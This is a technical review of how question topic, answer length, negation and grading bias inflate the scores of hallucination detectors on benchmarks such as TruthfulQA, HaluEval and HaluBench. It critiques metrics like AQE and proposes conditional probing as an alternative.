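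*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) used a language model to sort 877 questions about scientific papers into 15 types, and found that question type was significantly associated with whether the answer contained a hallucination. Questions asking for a quantity or a missing concept had more hallucinations than expected. The reported chi-square of 61.21 corresponds to an association of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), so question type alone was far from enough to predict whether an answer contained a hallucination. The test also did not separate a question's form from its subject, and some types may occur more often with difficult papers.

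Time-sensitive questions, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", are also easy to recognise. Seo and colleagues found them in Mintaka, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and expect models to do badly on them because models handle time poorly. They give examples but no separate accuracy figures. The answer key can also be out of date, so a newer model that gives Obama's current age may be labelled wrong. In either case, a detector can learn to predict an error from words like "how old" or "most recent".

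Mintaka's "date" tag is a poor way to find time-sensitive questions, because it marks questions whose answer is a date, and an answer such as a date of birth does not change. LLaMA-3-8B did slightly better on Mintaka's date questions than on those about named things.

### Questions with no right answer

SelfAware's labels are the same for every model, and the way its creators collected the questions makes the labels even easier to predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) took 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. The largest group, 27% of a sample, is about personal preferences. The 2,337 answerable questions came from three existing datasets, mainly SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about particular paragraphs. Yin and colleagues chose the answerable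 questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which should reduce differences in topic, but Quora posts and SQuAD questions may still differ in style.

SelfAware labels some questions answerable on the assumption that models know facts found in Wikipedia. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of these questions correctly. If it admitted that it didn't know the others, each admission would count as a mistake, because the label is the same whatever the model knows.

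If a model with the same 42.64% accuracy expressed doubt about every unanswerable question and every answerable one it would get wrong, it would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions and about 1,340 answerable ones. Its F1 score for finding unanswerable questions would be 0.61, lower than the 0.75 GPT-4 scored on a sample of 100, even though it recognised every gap in its own knowledge. Some of GPT-4's errors may reflect SQuAD questions that make little sense without their paragraph, which is another reason not to treat the fixed label as a record of what a model knows.

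Unanswerable questions can also distort ordinary correctness labels. As Seo and colleagues point out, if a model says its favourite colour is blue, one marker may accept the reply and another may reject it because a model has no favourite colour. Either rule gives all such replies the same label. If SelfAware's markers rejected them all and a model answered 42.64% of the other questions correctly, a classifier that only recognised unanswerable questions would predict the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.72.

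### Why an audit failed on yes/no questions

Guessing can also distort audits for faulty questions. Degtiarev and colleagues' audit compares models' answers to the same questions with and without the images. If accuracy is no higher with the image, the question may not need it. Accuracy was no higher with the image on 20.2% of MMStar's questions, but shuffling the image-free results across questions gave 17.0% by chance.

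They then tried the audit on HallusionBench, which has 951 yes/no questions about visual illusions and other images that tend to mislead models. Its creators had labelled which questions depend on the image and which use it only as a supplement. The audit's ranking of questions by how much the image improved accuracy predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

A single question with two options is a very noisy test of whether the image is needed. Suppose three models all answer correctly with the image and guess independently without it. With two options, all three have a 1 in 8 chance of guessing right, in which case the question appears not to need the image. With four options, the chance is 1 in 64.

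The audit also looks for mistakes in the answer key by flagging questions where all the models choose the same option but the key gives another. Such agreement is stronger evidence of a mistake when a question has four options than when it has two, because with only one wrong answer available, any models that are wrong must agree. Three models guessing at random would all choose the same wrong answer 1 time in 8 with two options and 3 times in 64 with four. This check did not run on HallusionBench, because the program looked for option letters and the models had answered yes or no.

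The audit still gave some signal for the benchmark as a whole. The share of questions on which the image brought no gain was 5.4 points above chance, and this excess was larger for questions that used the image only as a supplement (7.6 points) than for those that depended on it (3.4 points). Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the noise from guessing, but that noise remains when questions are ranked individually.

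The two-option format may not be the only reason for the failure. An illusion can mislead a model that would have guessed correctly without the image, so seeing the image may improve accuracy only a little even when the question depends on it. HallusionBench was the only yes/no benchmark in the study, so the effect of its format can't be separated from the effect of its unusual images.

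## Which cues sit in the answer text?

A detector that relies on topic and format treats all answers to the same question alike, because both are properties of the question. Other cues are in the answer text, and they are strongest in datasets where the model under test only reads prewritten answers, usually one right and one wrong for each question. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), most hallucination benchmarks use a language model to write the false answers, while RAGTruth and a few others contain ordinary model output.

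Prewritten answers add cues because the right and wrong ones often come from different writers. The right answer may be a few words from an older dataset's answer key, while the wrong one is a sentence from a chatbot that researchers told to write something false but plausible. A classifier that can recognise the writer can predict whether an answer is labelled correct without checking any facts. When a model writes its own answers, the right and wrong ones come from the same writer under the same instructions, which removes this difference, though others can remain.

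### Solving TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that tempt people to repeat a misconception. Its creators wrote both the questions and the reference answers. In the original multiple-choice version, each question has one right option and usually four or five wrong ones. Many wrong options paraphrase each other because the creators first wrote them to help grade free-form answers.

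*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts how critics beat this version with two test-taking tricks, neither of which requires reading the question. The first is to remove any option that implies another, since only one can be right. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so the first trick removes both. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the loss of innocence in children.

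A simple decision tree combines the rules. It checks how many options each rule leaves and guesses at random from the smaller set. On a sample of 256 questions, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| First rule, guessing where it doesn't settle the question | 57.1% |
| Odd one out | 73% |
| Decision tree, with a person applying the rules | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying the rules | 66.6% |

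The 79.6% is a theoretical figure based on hand labels, and it may be slightly too high because of an error in applying the first rule. The 66.6% comes from a working program that had no access to the questions. GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored about 60% when OpenAI released it.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has only two options, the right answer and a wrong answer expressing the misconception. They tried to keep the two answers similar in length and format. They also defended the earlier results, noting that models' scores on the two versions correlate closely. They argued that a model exploiting the extra options should have done better with more of them, but nearly all models did better with two.

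That argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and about 69% on the original version. The tricks could therefore have added up to 11 points to the original version's score without raising it above the two-option score. The correlation doesn't rule out such a gain either, because the models' scores would still correlate closely if every model gained about the same amount from the tricks.

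### Negation

Both rules compare several options, so a detector that reads one answer at a time can't use them, but it can use negation. In the two-option version, 25% of the right answers open with a negation such as "No" or "There is no", compared with 6% of the wrong ones. The formula for two topics gives an AUROC of 0.595 for a classifier that checks only for such an opening.

Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six features of the answer text:

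- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The experiment used 790 pairs of answers and kept both answers of a pair on the same side of each train-test split. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the two negation features. The word "no" appears in 195 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 right answers and none of the wrong ones.

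Negation is arguably a legitimate cue, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that nothing happens or that there is no such thing. But a classifier that has learned to trust negation will fail when the false answer contains it. Namjoo and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 write answers to 131 new questions with the styles reversed, so that the right answers are short positive statements and the wrong ones open with a negation. For example, one wrong answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

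A probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, trained on all the TruthfulQA pairs, chose the right answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A score that far below chance is good evidence that the probe had learned the style of true answers. Probes on some other models scored higher, such as 58.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. The wrong answers in the new pairs are rather contorted, and an automatic check found that 40 of the 111 pairs it covered no longer expressed quite the original misconception, so odd wording may explain some of the errors.

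A model that answers without seeing the question can draw on knowledge as well as style. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that scored 83% on the two-option version from the options alone. Some of that 83% presumably comes from knowledge, since a model can know that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs without seeing the question.

### Pruning the pairs that carry the cue

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean such a dataset, which they call Audit-Prune. It removes the pairs that do most to make the six features predictive. For pair i and feature f, let dᵢ,f be the right answer's value minus the wrong answer's, measured in standard deviations. Let β_f be the weight that the classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

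bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |dᵢ,f|,

where the sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset's average. A pair whose right answer has two more negations than its wrong one gets a high score. A pair with the extra negations in the wrong answer gets nothing for that feature.

Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and recalculates all the scores. It repeats this until the classifier's AUROC falls to a chosen threshold, then puts back any pairs it can without exceeding the threshold. The recalculation matters because removing pairs in the order of their initial scores never brought the AUROC below 0.583. With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 pairs and reached an AUROC of 0.528.

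That figure somewhat overstates how well pruning worked, since the program chose the pairs to make it low. The test with reversed styles is more independent. The Llama-3.2-3B probe chose the right answer in 45.0% of those pairs after training on the pruned set, compared with 24.2% after training on random subsets of the same size. So pruning removed much of the misleading cue, but the probe still did no better than guessing. Namjoo and colleagues tried representations from nine models, and five gave significantly better results with the pruned set than with the full one.

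The pruning is also less even than its creators suggest. It kept 1 of 10 pairs on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition, but all 11 in a category of questions that depend on the speaker's location. Removing a cue from the answers this way can change a dataset's mix of topics.

### HaluEval and the length of an answer

Length is a stronger cue in HaluEval than any cue in TruthfulQA. *HaluEval* (2023) describes how ChatGPT writes false answers and a filter then keeps the most difficult ones. The question-answering part of the dataset takes 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA, where answers are usually a name or a short phrase. ChatGPT's false answers tended to be whole sentences. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example in which the question asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The false answer names both buildings and places them in Albany, New York,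 although "New York City" would have been enough for a right answer.

On average, the false answers have 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The critics of TruthfulQA's original version also checked how well a single cut-off for length would separate right from wrong answers:

| Part of HaluEval | GPT-3.5 | Best cut-off for length |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
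| Summarising | 58.5% | 67.4% |

For question answering, the best rule was to call any answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination. The cut-offs were chosen and scored on the same data, so the figures are slightly too high, but a rule with one adjustable number can't overfit thousands of examples by much.

The audit by Namjoo and colleagues found similar results. Their six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question answering, but only 0.544 without those related to length. Equalising length may not fix every such dataset, however. MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical papers with false versions written by a model. The six features reach 0.821 there, while word count alone reaches only 0.710. In TruthfulQA, leaving out word count lowers the AUROC by just 0.005.

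The features do much worse on text that a model wrote freely. They reach 0.580 on 1,908 sentences from SelfCheckGPT, a dataset of biographies written by GPT-3. That is still above chance, so free generation weakens these cues but may not remove them.

### Testing the claims of PARALLAX

Cues in the answer text may also explain why detectors that read hidden states score highly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make this argument in *PARALLAX*, a May preprint that covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. But only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all the methods. The other 11 models were tested with a handful of methods on two datasets.

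The two researchers group the datasets by how the answers were produced. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal dataset, the model reads prewritten answers. They state that in RAGTruth and HaluBench, models answered freely. They conclude that most of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from cues in the first group. Two results provide most of the evidence. A control that compares only texts reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, and a probe called DRIFT falls from 0.96 to 0.62 when models freely generate the answers to HaluEval's questions.

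The control can't work as described. Its formula is

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(right answer)),

which measures how many words the two answers share, giving more weight to rare words. This yields one number per pair. If a pair's similarity is 0.3, both its right and its wrong answer score 0.3. Across the dataset, the right answers then have exactly the same scores as the wrong ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

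It is unclear what the control measured. The program may actually have compared each answer with the reference, which would explain the 0.98, since right answers would match perfectly. But such a control would need the answer key, which no detector has in use. It should also score close to 1 on TruthfulQA, where the right answers are also reference answers, but the reported figure there is 0.69. The conclusion about HaluEval still holds, because answer length gives nearly the same result without the key.

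The drop in DRIFT's score is more direct evidence. DRIFT is a probe that uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. Freely generated answers removed the contrast between ChatGPT's sentences and HotpotQA's short phrases, so we would expect a large drop if DRIFT had relied on it. However, the new answers also needed new labels, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they produced them. DRIFT's original score is also uncertain, because two other tables in the paper give its score on HaluEval as 0.91 and 0.64. If 0.64 is the score on the prewritten answers, there was hardly any drop.

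SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the hidden state at the last token, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in the same study, so it evidently didn't pick up the length cue at all.

### Were HaluBench's answers freely generated?

HaluBench provides the study's best evidence that probes work without textual cues. DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached about 0.91 on it with Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that the control is at chance, about 0.50, on datasets with free-form answers. But their table gives the control 0.77 on HaluBench and no value on RAGTruth, so neither dataset supports the statement.

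The paper that introduced HaluBench explains why a control might do well there. Ravi and colleagues assembled the benchmark as follows:

| Source | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval question answering | 10,000 | HotpotQA's answers and ChatGPT's false ones |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | Half from the answer keys, half altered by GPT-4o |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Ordinary model output |

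Therefore, only 6% of the examples are ordinary model output. For the four datasets in the middle row, Ravi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change a correct answer subtly so that it became wrong. This should leave fewer cues than HaluEval's method, since the altered answer keeps most of the original's wording. But two-thirds of HaluBench comes directly from HaluEval, and the six-feature classifier reaches 0.971 on that part.

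Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common in every part of the benchmark, and a classifier uses the six features on the HaluEval part but gives all other examples the same middling score. By a rough calculation, its AUROC on the whole benchmark would be about 0.91, the same as the two probes'. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample of 500 examples may have had a different mix, and nobody has shown that the probes relied on length. Still, the HaluBench result can't count as evidence that probes detect errors in freely generated answers.

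### The ceiling on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains ordinary model output, with errors marked by human annotators. PARALLAX reports in its text that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, and calls this the limit for such data. But its results table lists two scores outside that range: 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM.

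The low figure could be chance. If a fifth of the 500 examples served as the test set, as the paper states, a detector with no skill would typically score within about 0.06 of 0.5. But 0.78 is much too high to be chance. Either the entry is wrong, or one method found a signal in RAGTruth and the ceiling doesn't exist. The appendix repeats the 0.78, which makes a misprint a little less likely.

Even a correct ceiling would be hard to interpret. RAGTruth's annotated answers are older than Llama-3.3-70B, so Llama's hidden states for them represent text that another model wrote. A probe's low score on those hidden states doesn't show that it would fail on Llama's own answers.

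### When the grader has the same bias as the detector

Answer length can also inflate detectors' scores when models answer freely. Janiak and others reported in 2025 that length alone rivals much more complex detectors. Longer answers may really be wrong more often, because they contain more claims that could be false. But grading can also create this pattern, just as an incomplete answer key can make a topic look harder than it is.

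Santilli and others made the general argument in the same year: if a detector and a grader share a bias, AUROC shifts systematically, not at random. An example shows how. Suppose a model gives 1,000 short and 1,000 long answers, and half of each are right. A detector that scores short answers higher and looks at nothing else has an AUROC of 0.5 against the truth. Now suppose the grader demands close agreement with a short reference answer and therefore rejects 40% of the right long answers. The recorded labels are:

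| Answers | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 500 |
| Long | 300 | 700 |

Of the answers marked right, 62.5% are short, compared with 41.7% of those marked wrong, so the detector's AUROC rises to 0.60. If the grader had instead rejected 20% of the right answers regardless of length, it would have made just as many mistakes, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

The shared bias can also cause detectors to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector ignores length and has a little skill, with an AUROC of 0.58 against the truth. Against the faulty labels it scores about 0.57, because it sometimes gives high scores to right answers that the grader marked wrong. It then ranks below the useless detector.

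The direction of the error depends on the grader. A program that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response, like the one Snyder and colleagues used, gives a long response more chances to contain it by accident. Such a grader would favour detectors that score long responses as more likely to be correct over those that score short ones that way. Using two graders with different biases is a useful check, because an advantage that comes from length should shrink or reverse when the grader changes.

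This problem arises only if the detector also depends on length, as some confidence scores do. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.73 for three tokens and 0.28 for twelve, although the confidence per token is the same. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect. A 2026 study found no recurring dependence on length in uncertainty estimators, the methods that try to measure how unsure a model is. We therefore can't assume that every detector has this bias, though the finding doesn't refute the argument of Santilli and others, which concerns what happens when both biases are present.

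PARALLAX contains an example of each case, if its table is reliable. On HaluEval, where length predicts the label almost perfectly, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of only 0.49. A classifier trained on several statistics of the same probabilities, including the lowest one and how much they varied, reached 0.87. A longer answer has more tokens, so its lowest probability tends to be lower, and the classifier could have picked up length this way without being given a word count.

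## How much of a detector's score can the question alone explain?

When a dataset has tags for topic or format, anyone can calculate how well those cues predict a model's errors, but the tags don't cover cues that nobody has noticed. To estimate the effect of all the cues in a question together, Seo and colleagues proposed the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), the question-only score that they subtract from a probe's score.

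### How AQE works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put every question to the target model, here LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and record the correctness label k of each answer.
2. Encode each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which turns the question into a vector s′.
3. Train a small neural network φ′ to predict k from s′, and score it on the test questions. This score is the AQE.
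4. Train a network φ of the same design on the target model's hidden states s, and subtract the AQE from its score.

The reasoning starts from the idea that s contains question-side information s_Q and model-side information s_M. Let A be the score a classifier reaches. Seo and colleagues want A(φ(s_M)), but nobody can extract s_M from a hidden state and train a classifier on it alone. So they assume that the two kinds of information make separate contributions that add up:

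A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q)) + A(φ(s_M)).

Rearranging gives

A(φ(s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s)) − A(φ(s_Q)).

Since nobody can extract s_Q either, sBERT's vector takes its place:

A(φ(s_Q)) ≈ A(φ′(s′)) = AQE.

This last step also assumes that sBERT captures the same information about the question as the hidden state of a far larger model, which the researchers consider reasonable for simple properties such as topic. It further assumes that sBERT's knowledge of the world is unrelated to the target model's, which they infer from sBERT's small size.

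The equations make sense if A stands for AUROC above chance (AUROC minus 0.5). If A were the AUROC itself, two useless sources that each score 0.5 would add up to a perfect score of 1. The subtraction gives the same result either way, but under this definition a remainder of 0.10 means a gain of ten points, not an AUROC of 0.10.

Seo and colleagues' statement that the procedure involves no information about the target model is true of sBERT's vectors but not of the labels, which come from that model's own answers. The classifier can therefore learn that the model often gets birthplaces wrong. On ParaRel, the AQE was 0.826 for the 8B model and 0.860 for the 70B version.

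### The scores on six datasets

These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B. The last two columns compare them with a classifier that always gives the most common label, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

| Dataset | AQE (AUROC) | AQE (accuracy) | Most common label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 73.3% | 54.3% (right) | +19.0 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 72.5% | 67.3% (wrong) | +5.2 |
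| Explain | 0.694 | 65.7% | 68.4% (wrong) | −2.7 |
| HaluEval | 0.684 | 68.6% | 62.5% (wrong) | +6.1 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.681 | 82.4% | 80.2% (wrong) | +2.2 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 63.5% | 55.0% (right) | +8.5 |

Every prompt in Explain, the researchers' own dataset, consists of "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, such as Simone Biles. From HaluEval, they use only the questions and have LLaMA answer them, so the length of ChatGPT's prewritten answers cannot affect the results.

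The paper concludes that a classifier can easily exceed 0.70 without using anything from the model. Only ParaRel and HotpotQA are actually above 0.70, although the other four datasets come close. The paper gives no margins of error, but a standard approximation for Mintaka, which has 2,152 test questions, gives about two points either way. The AQEs are therefore clearly above chance, but the order of the five datasets below ParaRel is uncertain.

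AQE's accuracies are less impressive than the paper suggests. Seo and colleagues compare them with the share of questions the model answers correctly, and find AQE higher on every dataset. On SimpleQuestions, AQE is 82% accurate and the model answers 19% of questions correctly. But a classifier that called every answer wrong would be about 80% accurate, so reading the question adds only about two points.

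On Explain, AQE's accuracy (65.65%) is lower than that of always answering "wrong" (68.36%). A poorly placed threshold between right and wrong answers could explain this despite AQE's AUROC of 0.694, but the 68.36% is more likely a misprint. Another table in the paper gives the share of wrong answers as 57.66%. In the same experiments, a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.49 had an accuracy of exactly 57.66%, which is what a detector would get by calling every answer wrong if that were the true share. For the 70B model, the confidence score's accuracy also matches the share of the most common label, with 55.71% of answers being right. If 57.66% is correct, AQE beats always answering "wrong" on Explain by eight points.

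This also helps explain why the HotpotQA labels add up to more than 100%. The 42.33% of right answers listed for HotpotQA and Explain's 57.66% of wrong ones add up to 99.99%, as the paper's other pairs do. The remaining figures in that HotpotQA column are identical to HaluEval's. So the 42% probably belongs to Explain, and LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA was probably 33%. If so, the 42% no longer supports the conjecture that the 68% reported for bridge questions is an error rate.

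### What the probe adds

Seo and colleagues also trained probes on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Probe | AQE | Gap | AQE's lead over chance, as a share of the probe's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.104 | 66% |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 62% |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 | 56% |

The paper reports gaps of 0.085 for Mintaka and 0.122 for HotpotQA because it subtracts HaluEval's scores from both. The gaps above instead use each dataset's own AQE. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives gaps of 0.04 to 0.16.

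A classifier that sees only the question can thus match more than half of the probe's lead over chance on every dataset, and most of it on ParaRel. The remaining 16% on ParaRel can be read as the share that comes from model-side information only if we assume that the contributions of the question and the model are additive.

### Why the contributions do not add up

Combining two signals usually raises AUROC by less than the sum of their separate gains over chance, even when neither signal repeats the other. Suppose a question-side signal and a model-side signal each have an AUROC of 0.76. If each signal's values follow one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, and the two signals are unrelated within each group, the best combination reaches 0.84. Subtracting the question-side score from the combined score leaves 0.08 for the model-side signal, although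 that signal alone beats chance by 0.26.

The loss is greatest where the question-only baseline is already strong. Running the same calculation backwards from the observed gaps gives an implied AUROC for the model-side signal of about 0.73 on Mintaka, 0.75 on HotpotQA, 0.78 on ParaRel and 0.81 on Explain. ParaRel has the smallest gap but the second-strongest implied signal. These values assume the bell curves and that sBERT captured all the question-side information, so they are only illustrative. Still, they show that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less model-side information.

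The problem is worse when the detector and the baseline can predict the same errors, because subtracting the baseline's score attributes all of that overlap to the question. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 80% of the questions about famous people and 20% of those about obscure people, and it answers correctly exactly when it has stored the answer. A detector that reads directly whether the answer is stored has an AUROC of 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, a baseline that recognises famous names reaches 0.80. Subtraction leaves the detector with only 0.20 of its 0.50 lead over chance, even though it never used fame.

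Seo and colleagues call AQE a Shapley-based metric. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a joint result among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. AQE uses only the order in which the question comes first. The other order would require the score from model-side information alone, which is the unknown that AQE is meant to estimate.

### What the encoder misses and what it knows

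If the sBERT embedding lacks a cue that the hidden state contains, the comparison counts that cue as model-side information. The comparison also favours the probe slightly, because Seo and colleagues use validation data to choose the target model's best layer, while the baseline uses a single vector.

Whether a probe on a model's hidden states outperforms a classifier that sees only text can depend on which text classifier is used. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests several on the same logic puzzles, giving each the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, well above the 0.641 of a classifier that weighs words by how rare they are, but slightly below the 0.770 of DeBERTa, a text encoder fine-tuned for the task. A larger text model isn't always better, since a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored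 only 0.552. These scores are also unstable because the test included just 45 wrong answers. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when responses were labelled by the first final answer they gave instead of the last.

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, fitted a text encoder called ModernBERT to the question text, to predict the errors of Qwen 3.5 4B. They compared it with a probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers:

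| Dataset | Question text | Probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (general reasoning) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| MedQA (clinical exam questions) | 0.53 | 0.63 |

They had also trained the model to make its hidden states predict its errors, but this raised the probe's AUROC by at most 0.04. Their explanation is that difficulty is visible in BBH's questions, while success on MedQA depends on whether the model knows the fact. That is plausible, but the version of BBH they used also pools sixteen tasks, so a question-only classifier may be able to predict many errors just by recognising the task. MedQA's questions all follow the style of one exam. The classifier's score of 0.53 on MedQA makes a strong topic or format cue unlikely there, though another encoder might find one.

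A stronger encoder extracts more information from the question, but it also adds more information from its own training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers built on an OpenAI text encoder that represents each question by 3,072 numbers. An encoder trained on a large amount of text may encode which people and places are well known, and a language model is likely to have stored facts about those same people and places. sBERT may do this to some extent too. Its small size limits how much knowledge it can store, but that knowledge can still be related to the target model's, because famous names are likely to appear more often than obscure ones in both models' training data.

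Every prompt in Explain has the same wording except for the name, so question format can't explain the AQE of 0.694. The classifier may have relied on the kind of subject, such as a battle or a video game, or on how famous the subject is. Whether fame counts as question-side information is debatable. Anyone can look it up, but it isn't written in the question, and it may be the main reason the model answers correctly.

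AQE also depends on how limited sBERT and its classifier are. For a fixed model, the text of the prompt completely determines the hidden state just before the answer, so a classifier with unlimited computing power could simulate the model from the question and reproduce that state exactly. The question alone would then explain everything the probe can do, and AQE would no longer be informative.

### Adding the question to the probe

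Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed an alternative to subtraction. They were studying grammar, where the usual baseline B is a vector for a word without its context. Subtraction compares a representation R with that baseline:

Perf(R) − Perf(B),

where Perf is a classifier's performance. But R may contain exactly what B lacks. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so B does well. A representation that held only the exceptions would score lower than B, and subtraction would make it look worthless. Conditional probing gives the classifier both:

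Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros fill the place of R in the second classifier, so the difference is what R adds for someone who already has B.

In hallucination prediction, B would be the question features or sBERT's vector, and R would be the hidden state. The earlier example of two topics, with accuracies of 80% and 20%, shows how the two methods differ. A classifier that uses only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80. The table lists four cases for what the hidden state might contain.

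| What the hidden state contains | Alone | With the topic | Subtraction | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the topic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a partial signal of correctness, equally good on both topics | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| The topic and the partial signal | 0.86 | 0.86 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Whether the model has stored the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The partial signal is present for 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the first row, the hidden state only repeats the topic, and both methods correctly show that it adds nothing. In the second, subtraction gives a negative result for a useful signal, and conditional probing corrects this. Conditional probing doesn't help with the perfect detector in the last row, because it still attributes to the question all the information that the question and the hidden state share.

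The AQE would be 0.80 in all four rows because it depends only on the questions and the labels. A high AQE therefore shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, not that a given probe uses it.

Conditional probing can also be used with confidence scores. Seo and colleagues don't subtract AQE from these scores, because each is only a single number. On ParaRel, the confidence score's AUROC was 0.71 and the AQE was 0.83. Subtraction would give −0.12, which doesn't show whether confidence improves on a prediction from the question. We could test that by training one classifier on the question features and another on those features plus the confidence score, then comparing the two.

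### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues base their method on a theory of usable information. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but someone without the key can't use it. The theory therefore measures information relative to a set V of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a representation R, is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log p(Y | R) that any classifier in V can reach,

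where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The usable information that R adds to B is then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

The usable information that R adds to B can't be negative, because a classifier given both can ignore R. It is zero if R is independent of the pair (B, label). The hidden state can add usable information even if a powerful enough classifier could work everything out from the question, because the model has already done computation that the allowed classifiers can't do themselves.

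Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a text model with twelve layers above its word vectors. Conditional probing showed that only the part already readable from the word itself fades. But the guarantee that the conditional gain is never negative applies to the best possible classifier, and real classifiers have limited training data. In theory, the conditional gain also can't be smaller than the result of subtraction, but for sentiment in one layer of another model, ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues measured a conditional gain of 0.17 bits and a subtraction result of 0.18 bits.

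### A measured case

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives a measured example using correctness labels for 1,164 new logic questions. It again read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The baseline combined six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, with the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

| Input | AUROC |
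|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.734 |

Subtracting the scores gives 0.002, which suggests that the hidden states offer nothing new. The conditional gain, which measures what the hidden states add to the question features and token probabilities in the baseline, is 0.053. Its 95% interval is wide, from −0.006 to 0.109, because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, so the study rightly calls the result unresolved. The baseline also isn't based only on the question, since token probabilities come from the model and are a form of confidence.

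The study also describes an easy mistake in its earlier versions. They joined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states to a handful of other features and compressed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. After compression, the other features carried only 0.011% of the weight. The combined classifier therefore scored the same as one using hidden states alone, and the supposed conditional gain was just the hidden-state score minus the score of the other features. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixes this.

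Another way to control for a known feature is to remove it from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this for prompt length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, it uses the training data to fit a straight line that predicts the number from prompt length, then keeps only the difference between the number and the prediction. This works for one simple feature, but it can miss nonlinear relationships. It also removes any information about the model that varies with length, so overlapping information is again credited to the question.

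### How much room a dataset leaves

A gain of 0.06 means more when the baseline is already at 0.83 than when it is at 0.67, because less room remains. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places a probe's score between a floor, which simple inputs can already reach, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the result is the share of it that the probe covers:

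U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

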